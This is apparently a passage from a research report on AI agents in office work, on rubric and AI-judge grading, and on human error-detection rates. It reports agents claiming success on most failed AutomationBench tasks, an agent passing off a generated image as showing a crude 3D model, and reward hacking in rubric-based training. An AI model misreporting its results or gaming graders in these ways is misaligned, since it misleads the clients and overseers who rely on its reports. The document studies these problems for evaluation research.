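| APEX-Agents | An AI judge, with a rubric | The right facts in the answer | 75.5% (September 2026, version 1.1) |
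| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | Work at least as good as a paid freelancer's | 15.8% of projects (2026) |
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | Experienced workers | Text a manager could use without edits | Over 70% on 90-minute tasks (third quarter of 2025) |

The choice of grader alone could explain a good part of the difference between the second and third rows. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of its human evaluators, the judge passed two to three times as many projects by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Results also vary between benchmarks. Agents completed about a quarter of the real-world work tasks in one from the University of California, Berkeley, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026).

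### Checkable work that agents still get wrong

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents on tasks that a program can grade completely. An agent carries out a workflow across several office applications, and a program then checks that everything in those applications is correct. One wrong entry fails the whole task. Models score poorly. According to an analysis cited in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failed attempts, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

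The all-or-nothing rule explains some of the low scores, because an agent can meet 65% of a rubric and still complete nothing. But the failures also fit Patel's point that a task must be grindable, since agents cannot practise freely in a company's live applications. Similarly, with Ho's footnotes, the agent had trouble operating the website, which is unrelated to whether anyone could check the result. Ho cites a finding that the tasks models can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter when they have to work through a screen.

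Sometimes a test exists but covers only part of the standard. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether it would be better for her taxes to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, she must have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly concluded that either date would do. It didn't mention that she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale fell through.

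The agent's answer would pass a test that compared its conclusion with the right one. Most clients would accept it too, since they hire an adviser because they don't know the rule.

In one example from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and an attractive picture that was supposed to show it. The model was a crude, untextured shape, and the agent had made the picture with an image generator. A client impressed by the picture would have sent the work back after opening the model.

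Both agents did well on the part that was easiest to see. This suggests a narrower version of the prediction, that agents do worse on the parts of a task that are hard to check. Tax advice, for example, includes a calculation that is easy to check and a harder-to-check decision about what else the client should know. A single score for the whole task doesn't show how the agent did on each part, and a score for the calculation alone makes it look as if the agent has done the whole job.

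### Harder work, missing context and commercial value

Even if agents clearly did worse on hard-to-check work, that would not prove that the difficulty of checking was the cause. Those tasks may simply be harder to do. People also find it harder to design an informative experiment than to tidy a dataset, for reasons unrelated to how either is graded.

Researchers often use the time a task takes a person as a stand-in for its difficulty, but this works badly here. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the success rate falls only from 60% to about 53% when a task takes ten times as long. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall with length at all. Studies of programming and similar tasks, including work by the AI evaluator METR, found that success falls steeply as tasks get longer. Differences in grading may explain part of the contrast. A single wrong line can make a program of any length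 fail its tests, while a reader may forgive or miss a wrong sentence in a long report. An easy-to-check task and a hard-to-check task that take a person equally long may therefore not be equally difficult for an agent.

Hard-to-check tasks may also need more local knowledge. Ho thought Claude's article suffered partly because Claude knew too little about his preferences. He also thought Claude had more trouble with data analysis and graphs than with prose. Missing context explains the cluttered graphic less convincingly, since Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style. On the Remote Labor Index, the brief and files contain everything the freelancer needed, and the best agent still failed at five out of six projects.

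A third possible cause is AI developers' priorities, which Karpathy also blamed for the lag. Epoch AI puts the number of software engineers in the US at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writers at roughly $70,000. Multiplying these figures gives a total wage bill about nine times as large for software engineers. Ho expects slower progress in writing because it has less commercial value and is difficult to score. We can't separate these two effects using the scores, because software engineering is both the most valuable office skill to automate and one of the easiest to test.

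### What benchmarks leave out

Wei's caveat about popular tests applies to these benchmarks too, because their designers tend to leave out work that nobody can grade. Ho compares this to searching under a streetlight. The Remote Labor Index accepts only projects whose output an evaluator can judge by looking or listening. APEX-Agents requires answers that a model can compare with a list of facts. Mertens and colleagues had fewer such restrictions, but they kept only tasks that a model could do in text and that seemed likely to take at least 10% less time with its help.

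Benchmarks that favor easy-to-check tasks make agents look better than they are at office work as a whole. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy-to-check tasks and 30% of hard-to-check ones, and an office has equal amounts of both. The agent would succeed at 55% of the office's tasks, but it would score 75% on a benchmark in which nine tasks in ten are easy to check.

Choosing tasks with checkable answers also makes the gap between fields look smaller. The legal questions that a benchmark designer can include resemble accounting questions more than they resemble the rest of a lawyer's work. A benchmark built on the consultancy's export could ask which large customers are not renewing. An agent would probably find the note on page 31, and a program could mark the answer. But the question already includes the idea that a customer might be leaving, which the agent missed when it had to decide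 for itself what belonged in the summary.

Most benchmarks also leave out the context of a task. Brand and Burnham note that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives one set of instructions and returns one result. It can't ask what the client wants and has no company policy to keep in mind. They expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more of their time checking, not that whole jobs disappear. Epoch's own test avoids some of these problems because it starts from work that somebody needed, but as a result it has few tasks and requires a lot of grading.

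### What the results give to each view

Epoch's results fit Wei and Karpathy's view. Agents did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, and the first task that Epoch partly handed over was a basic chart. The failures on AutomationBench count against a strong version of the view, in which being easy to check is enough for agents to do a task well, but not against Karpathy's version, which also requires that a model can practise the task many times.

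The workers' ratings rose by a similar amount for short and long tasks, which gives some support to Amodei's expectation that skills will carry over from checkable work. APEX-Agents supports it less than the scores suggest, because its rubrics turn legal and financial questions into checkable ones, and developers can train on similar rubrics. A model could reach 75% that way without any skill carrying over from mathematics or code. If that is what happened, the rise in scores fits Karpathy's later view that people can make almost any work checkable to some extent.

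Patel can explain why agents failed to publish an article that anyone could have checked, and why local preferences matter for writing. He has more trouble explaining the results on the freelance projects, which need little knowledge of a particular workplace. The main result for Catalini and colleagues is that a person still has to find and correct the mistakes in work that meets two-thirds of a rubric. None of these scores measures how long that takes.

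A better comparison would have professionals and agents do the same tasks from the same sources. Researchers could plant facts like the note on page 31 in a set of invented company files, ask for both a table and a summary, and grade the summaries by whether they report what was planted. Graders would then have a known answer for work that normally lacks one. Suppose the professionals met the standard on 95% of the tables and 75% of the summaries, and the agents on 85% and 45%. The agents would do 40 points worse on summaries than on tables, but 20 of those points would be because summaries are harder for everyone. The dispute is over the other 20. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 120 tasks of each kind.

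One way to test Patel's explanation would be to give half of the agents a written account of what the client cares about. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink for that half. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the gap closes as training broadens, as Amodei expects. Only a developer could separate the effects of transfer and direct practice. It could train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks and another on both checkable tasks and rubric-graded documents, then compare the summaries they write.

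## Can rubrics and AI judges stand in for a correct answer?

To train an agent to write memos or summaries, a developer needs a score for every attempt, but these documents have no correct answer to compare with. Developers usually use a rubric instead. Experts give each criterion a weight, an AI judge decides which criteria the attempt meets, and a program divides the weight of those criteria by the total weight. The resulting score can serve as a benchmark grade or a training reward.

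### Five criteria for a client memo

Suppose the partner at the invented consultancy wants a memo to the client about the year's sales and writes the rubric below. Two agents each write a memo.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States sales of $4.77 million and growth of 6% | 5 | Met | Met |
| Reports the loss of any customer worth more than a tenth of sales | 5 | Not met | Met |
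| Ranks the regions by growth | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Names the most common complaint | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Fits on two pages, with headings | 3 | Met | Met |
| Score | 20 | 15 (75%) | 13 (65%) |

Memo A leaves out the departing customer and still scores 75%. The partner would reject it, because the client might plan next year's production around orders that won't come. Memo B scores 65%, but the partner could send it after adding two sentences.

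Memo A wins because adding up the scores lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. The partner could give the lost-customer criterion more weight, but it would need more than half of the total to guarantee that a memo that leaves out the customer never outscores one that includes it. Only one criterion can have that much weight, and a memo with the wrong sales total would be just as unacceptable.

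The partner also has to know which criteria to include. If nobody at the consultancy has read page 31, nobody may think to write the second criterion. Memo A would then meet the other four and score 100%.

### How often experts agree

Another option is to skip the criteria and ask an expert which of two documents is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, uses this method. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy and take an expert seven hours on average.

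For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation looked at the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results, from September 2025. The experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time. A tie counts as half an agreement with a win for either side, so experts who tossed coins would agree about 50% of the time.

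How worrying the 71% agreement rate is depends on why the experts disagree. They may be making mistakes. Suppose one document in each pair really is better, and each expert picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. Ignoring ties, two experts would agree 71% of the time if each was right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time, so a developer could get a reliable verdict by paying for more experts.

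But the experts may also want different things. One may prefer a memo that opens with the 6% growth, and another may prefer one that opens with the departing customer. Adding more experts would then show which preference is more common, but not whether it suits this client. The 71% figure doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. The experts could separate the two by discussing the pairs they disagree on, since people usually concede an arithmetic error once somebody points it out, but may keep their taste.

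Agreement was also highest for the weaker models, whose work experts could more easily tell apart from a professional's. Expert comparison therefore becomes less decisive as agents improve.

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points below the experts' agreement with one another. Under the same assumptions, the gap in accuracy would be slightly larger, with the grader right about 75% of the time and an expert 82%. The grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models give higher scores to their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

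Work that loses a comparison can still meet the acceptance standard. When experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and judged the model's work to be better in another 23%. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so an employer could have used them. Work that wins may still be unacceptable, since the better of two memos may leave out the customer.

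### Newer scores and successors

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPval scores had passed 70 and were close to levelling off by May 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September model, doesn't list a GDPval result.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a version of the benchmark in which AI judges replace the experts. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The June 2026 version set experts' work at about 1000, according to a wiki page, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. If version 2.1 uses the same reference point, which it may not, the judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work to an expert's more than 99 times in 100. But Epoch held leading models to its standard for employees and accepted none of their work.

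Harder benchmarks have taken GDPval's place. JobBench gives agents cluttered and sometimes contradictory files, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%. On *GDPx*, a November benchmark covering fields such as chip design, finance and law, the best model scored 12%. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP, because they expect AI's early revenue to come from a few fields where the strongest models pay off most.

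OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains on the GDPval benchmark to faster growth in business use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that the correlation was 0.34 across 19 types of department. That would account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments, and with only 19 of them, a correlation this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

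### Training on rubrics

Expert comparison is too slow for training, in which a model may make hundreds of thousands of attempts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics with an AI judge instead. A model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, working from a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

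In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, this version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model whose judge had simply graded each answer from 1 to 10.

The reference answers mattered a good deal. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, training with a simple grade from 1 to 10 led to a score of 23.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer raised this to 32.0%, and rubrics written from a reference answer raised it to 35.9%, about the same as rubrics by physicians (34.8%). So a model can write useful criteria on its own, but it does better when somebody has already produced a good answer, which nobody has done for an unusual client memo.

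Part of the HealthBench gain may not be real, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. An agent that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would have benefited from them again in the test. Such mistakes can't explain the 7% relative gain that rubric training produced on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers.

Amodei is betting that skills transfer in the other direction, from checkable tasks to the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes an experiment in which exact scoring for problems with a set answer, combined with rubrics for open-ended questions, worked better than either method alone. If skills had carried over completely from the checkable problems, the rubrics would have added nothing, though some skills may still have carried over.

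### When the score rises and the work gets worse

An agent can raise its score either by doing better work or by exploiting weaknesses in the grading. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the score gain came from better work. They trained models on medicine and science tasks using one judge's scores, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same answers with the same rubrics.

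With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, many of the gains were false. Early in the medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that it had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share they rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires the memo to name the departing customer and state what its orders were worth. A judge might accept a memo that gives only the name, treat a remark that the client should "broaden its customer base" as a report of the loss, or accept a paragraph on customer turnover in general. An agent that learns to write such paragraphs gets credit without reporting that the customer is leaving.

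A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred its medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving things out. Listing every way a memo could mislead is much harder than listing what it should contain.

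In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised a small model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria it had trained on. Its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The paper attributes much of the damage to combining rubric criteria in a weighted sum.

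The researchers could see this incentive before any training. Deleting the key advice from an answer lowered its reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it, but naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% didn't improve their score on the physicians' criteria, so length alone wasn't the problem. This casts some doubt on adjusting scores for length, as OpenAI does when it reports GPT-6 Astra's results on a version of HealthBench.

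Their remedy was to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its credit. In the memo example, the partner could group the sales figures with the lost customer, and the regions with the complaints. Memo A would then fall to 50%, while Memo B would stay at 65%. In the experiment, grouping with failure clauses raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the other score. This was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

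JobBench also gives credit only for complete chains of criteria, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a long-document test in which an answer must meet every criterion. Such strict rules work better for final grading than for training. If nearly every attempt scores zero, a model can learn little from the scores, which is why Wei wanted rewards that can rank many attempts.

Other researchers keep the sum but try to make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which earns credit for good organisation whatever the content. It proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single template always earns credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them before training starts.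 *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality fell while the total score rose, and compared answers on each aspect separately. None of these fixes can supply the criterion about page 31 if nothing in the training data suggests that it matters.

Most of this evidence comes from small models in medicine and science, and office writing may be less vulnerable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the ordinary weighted sum to writing tasks, and two AI judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's work almost every time. They preferred it less consistently in dialogue. One missed decision can ruin medical advice, while creative writing may have no single point it must include. A client memo that has to report a lost customer seems closer to the medical case.

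### Questions with answers in the sources

Developers can also look for open-ended questions whose answers follow from published documents. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds such questions automatically. It relies on the fact that checking a conclusion against evidence someone has already collected is much easier than finding and interpreting the right evidence.

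VADE builds questions from sources such as company filings and court opinions. One agent writes an analysis based on quoted passages, and a program checks that every quotation is exact and every calculation is correct. A second agent receives the evidence without the conclusions and has to reach its own. A third compares the two analyses and goes back to the sources to find the cause of each difference. The system writes a question only after the analyses match, along with a list of what the answer must contain and which errors automatically fail it.

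One question is whether loans at SouthState, a US bank, had become riskier when its reserve for bad loans grew by 33% in six months. The increase isn't evidence of riskier loans, because the filings show that total lending grew by 39%, partly through an acquisition, and the reserve fell from 1.37% to 1.31% of loans. All six models in the first test reached this conclusion, but each added a claim of its own. Three attributed the change in the reserve to the acquisition, which the sources don't establish, and an answer that makes this claim fails.

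The system produced 1,000 finance tasks and 372 legal ones. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 of the finance tasks and found that 93.5% needed no substantial correction. Most of the faults in the others were unfair scoring rules, such as rules that rejected a reasonable alternative answer.

AI judges agreed with human reviewers on 96.7% of individual items, far above GDPval's 66%. The two figures measure different things, since it is easier to agree on whether an answer gives a reserve ratio of 1.31% than on which of two reports is better. A typical task also has about 20 items, and an answer must pass all of them. If disagreements were independent, judges and reviewers would agree on every item of an answer only about half the time. That share is probably higher in practice, because disagreements probably cluster in a few difficult answers.

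The tasks also work as training material. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on successful solutions to 400 finance tasks, and its pass rate on 75 new tasks rose from 6.7% to 21.3%. Its pass rate also rose from 29.6% to 51.9% on Finance Agent Benchmark v2, which other people had written, so skills can carry over between sets of finance questions with definite answers. The experiment didn't test the bigger step of carrying those skills over to a memo whose readers disagree about what it should say.

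VADE leaves out any question that its sources don't settle. It could use the consultancy's export for a question about whether 6% growth shows that the client's sales are secure, because the note on page 31 provides evidence to quote. It couldn't use the export for a question about whether to move two salespeople to the western region, or how to break the news about the customer to a nervous managing director. VADE also can't cover work that depends on private conversations or unpublished data. Because every task states its objective, the agent never has to work out which question the client should have asked.

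### Shared blind spots

Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can check AI, because similar models may miss the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training judge also detected less of the damage than an unrelated judge.

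Independent reproduction doesn't fully solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues describe a test case in which a second agent reproduced the first agent's answer from the same incomplete selection of evidence, although the full sources supported a better one. Two agents given only the first 30 pages of the sales export would likewise agree that nothing was wrong.

One response is to use judges from different companies. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with their three stronger models, and VADE uses two such judges, with a third to settle disagreements. But agreement between models is weak evidence by itself. Li and colleagues found that scores from JobBench's inexpensive judge differed from Claude Opus 4.5's by less than 1%, which shows that the cheaper judge can replace Opus, but not that either would agree with an accountant.

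A better solution is to give the judge information that the author didn't have. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric improved judges of every size, especially the smallest. If the rubric includes the consultancy's rule about lost customers, the judge doesn't have to notice the omission unaided. The judge will still miss things, but mainly those that the rubric's writer also missed, so a rubric written by another AI model from the same summary would help little.

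Human graders have blind spots too, and the three stronger models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. That is a fair defense of AI judges when the alternative is a single expert. But agreement with experts can't reveal omissions that all the experts miss, because a judge that matches them will miss those omissions too.

Researchers could measure shared blind spots by planting errors in documents and recording which judges miss the same ones. Suppose two judges each find 240 of 300 planted omissions. If their mistakes are independent, the second will find about 48 of the 60 that the first missed. If it finds only 15, its approval adds little to the first judge's. The test should include judges from the same model family as the AI that wrote the documents, as well as unrelated ones. It should also include real errors from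 past work, because planted ones may be easier to spot.

A judge that does well on this test could still fail once a model has trained against it. Researchers could check for this by saving copies of the model at several stages of training and asking professionals whether they would use each memo the copies wrote. The professionals would have the sources open and would not know which copy wrote which memo. A developer could trust the judge's score as long as the share of usable memos rose with it, and should stop training when that share levelled off. If three professionals each spent an hour on every memo, assessing 200 memos from each of five stages would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but AI models gave the final verdict.

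## How many errors reviewers find in work done by people

Professionals who check a memo with the sources open still miss some of its errors. To measure how many, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them. In documents written by people, the share of errors that a reviewer finds, called the detection rate, ranges from about 90% for obvious misspellings to 11% for a change that shows up only in another document. These experiments suggest that human checking is often unreliable even when reviewers take their time, although Catalini and colleagues treat it as reliable.

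### Papers, spreadsheets and proofreading

The *BMJ*, a medical journal, has tested the outside experts who review its papers. In the 1990s, researchers put eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who returned a review found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

A decade later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing. They spent an average of nearly two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Reviewers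 may have noticed somewhat more errors than they listed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the rest.

Some of the reviewers took a short training course, either in a workshop or on their own. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the medical evidence, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors (36%) and untrained reviewers found 2.7 (30%). Cochrane has little confidence in this difference. According to ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes openness in peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

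People do better on spreadsheets. For *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), Bishop and McDaid planted 42 errors in a small workbook of payroll, office expenses and projections. Thirteen professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72% of them, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%. Four of the errors were clerical slips such as misspellings, which most of the professionals thought irrelevant. Without those four, the professionals' rate rises to 77%.

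Earlier experiments produced lower rates. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, says that people working alone find 50% to 60% of errors. In one of these experiments, described in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), people found 56% of the errors, and experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones. Bishop and McDaid, however, found that professionals did better, especially on formulas. They suspect that the earlier study missed this difference because participants rated their own expertise.

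Participants who inspected more of the workbook tended to correct more errors. Bishop and McDaid recorded every cell that each participant selected, and the number of cells inspected accounted for 64% of the variation in errors corrected. People can't find a wrong formula in a cell they never open, but this correlation doesn't prove that looking at more cells would have helped everyone, since more careful people probably also think harder about each cell.

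In proofreading, the detection rate depends heavily on the type of error. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 people passages of about 350 words with 24 errors in each, and seven minutes per passage. They found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors in meaning. One error in meaning has masses of ice moving down a mountain because of snow that is "never building up", which is grammatical, so only a reader who follows the argument will notice it.

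Shafto also printed some passages with every error in bold italics. People then corrected 83% of the errors, compared with 59% when they had to find the errors themselves. This partly supports Christiano's view that a fault is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, although people still failed to correct about one in six of the marked errors.

### The errors that people miss most

Omissions are among the hardest errors to find. In a 1999 spreadsheet experiment by Panko, people found them much less often than wrong calculations or flawed logic, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

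Reports of clinical trials give a more precise figure because researchers have agreed on what a report must contain. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) used 119 real manuscripts with their original errors. Pairs of experts identified which required details were missing, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. The journals' own reviewers had pointed out only 20% of these gaps, even though a gap counted as found if any one reviewer mentioned it.

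The experts also looked for switched outcomes. Researchers are supposed to register the main outcome they will measure before a trial begins, so that they can't pick a more flattering one afterwards. A reviewer can only catch a switch by comparing the paper with the register. The journals' reviewers caught 11% of the switches.

Chauvin and colleagues then gave the manuscripts to junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each completed a training module and worked through one manuscript with an online checklist, which included comparing the main outcome with the register. They found 86% of the gaps and 61% of the switches, more than the journals' reviewers, who had more expertise but weren't asked to check for these problems. But they also wrongly flagged 39% of the items that were complete, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers. The comparison somewhat favors the checklist,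 because it required an answer on every item, while an ordinary reviewer may notice a gap without mentioning it.

Students checking spreadsheets also found more spelling errors when they were warned about them. Bishop and McDaid's students found only 11% of the clerical errors. In an earlier experiment with a nearly identical workbook, the instructions said there might be spelling errors, and students found 66%.

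Reviewers can notice that something is wrong and still leave flawed reasoning uncorrected. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook took a figure from another sheet and multiplied it by four to turn a quarterly amount into a yearly one. It pointed to the wrong cell, and the right cell already held a yearly amount, so the multiplication was wrong too. Of the 13 professionals, 11 noticed that the formula was wrong, but only 5 fixed it correctly. Most of the other 6 corrected the reference but left the multiplication, which made a year's expenses four times too large.

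The table orders the errors by how often people found them. The figures from Shafto and from Bishop and McDaid count only errors that people also corrected.

| Error | What a reviewer needs to catch it | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that isn't a word | The word itself | 85–95% | *Thinking is Bad* |
| Payroll entry that breaks company policy | The written rule | 85% | Bishop and McDaid, professionals |
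| Wrong formula | The formula and the cells it uses | 79% | Bishop and McDaid, professionals |
| Word that changes the meaning | The sense of the passage | 39% | Shafto |
| Major flaw in a medical paper | Knowledge of research methods | 30% | Cochrane, untrained reviewers |
| Detail missing from a trial report | Knowledge of what belongs there | 20% | Chauvin and colleagues, usual review |
| Switched outcome | The trial register | 11% | Chauvin and colleagues, usual review |

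Different people did these tasks under different conditions, so small gaps between rows mean little. But reviewers find a smaller share of the errors as more of the information they need is outside the page. The note on page 31 of the invented consultancy's sales export combines the last two difficulties, because a reviewer has to think to ask whether any customers are leaving and then open the export to check.

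### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments used material with far more errors than real documents contain. Shafto's passages had one error for every 15 words. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of the targets they are looking for when targets are rare. In their visual search task, people looked at a series of images and decided whether each contained a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

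Many later experiments have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the share of targets found, after subtracting false alarms, fell from 58% when half of the images contained a target to 40% when a tenth did. Specialists who read breast scans also missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. In a game about airport security, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

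The effect also appeared in a simulated clerical job, where people handled 300 emails, some of which were cyberattacks. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from other things about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one.

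A simple model shows how this raises the number of misses. Suppose a reviewer gives each figure in a report a suspicion score. Correct figures average 0 and wrong ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who queries everything above 1 finds 84% of the wrong figures and needlessly queries 16% of the correct ones. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts needless queries to 2% of the correct figures, but the reviewer then misses half of the wrong ones.

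Raising the threshold can be sensible when errors are rare. In this model, if a missed error does as much harm as a needless query, the best threshold is 1 when half of the figures are wrong and 3.3 when only one in a hundred is. A threshold of 3.3 lets nine errors in ten through. But if a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a needless query, the best threshold is 1 even when only one figure in a hundred is wrong. The prevalence effect does damage when missed errors are very harmful and reviewers respond to how rare errors are instead of how harmful they are.

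Boredom may also explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the searches, whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If they are right, shorter sessions may help a reviewer more than a reminder to be suspicious.

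Many remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, splitting the image in two, and making people wait before answering. Filming people improved their detection in general but didn't shrink the gap between rare and common targets. Results for having two people search are mixed.

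Asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether there was a target, worked better and made the effect disappear. The effect returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. At an airport, this method would mean stopping every passenger. In an office it could take less time, since a reviewer who has to name the most doubtful figure in a slide deck can look up that figure in a minute or two.

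Becker and colleagues planted a known target in 50 searches, mixed these with 250 ordinary ones, and told people afterwards where each planted target had been. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary searches. But the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planting wrong totals in reports would probably do little to help reviewers find omissions.

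The prevalence effect matters more as the people or machines producing the work become more accurate. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images containing 500, and 3 in 1,000 images containing 10. Fewer errors get through in total, so greater accuracy still helps, but the share missed rises from 7% to 30%. An office that measured its reviewers when drafts were full of errors will therefore overestimate the share they catch once drafts improve. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, since authors tend to fix the obvious ones first.

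### What a second and third reviewer add

Suppose two reviewers each find 60% of the errors in a document. If their misses are unrelated, the share they both miss is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. In general, *n* reviewers who each find a share *p* together miss

(1 − p)^n

so three reviewers would miss 6% and four would miss less than 3%.

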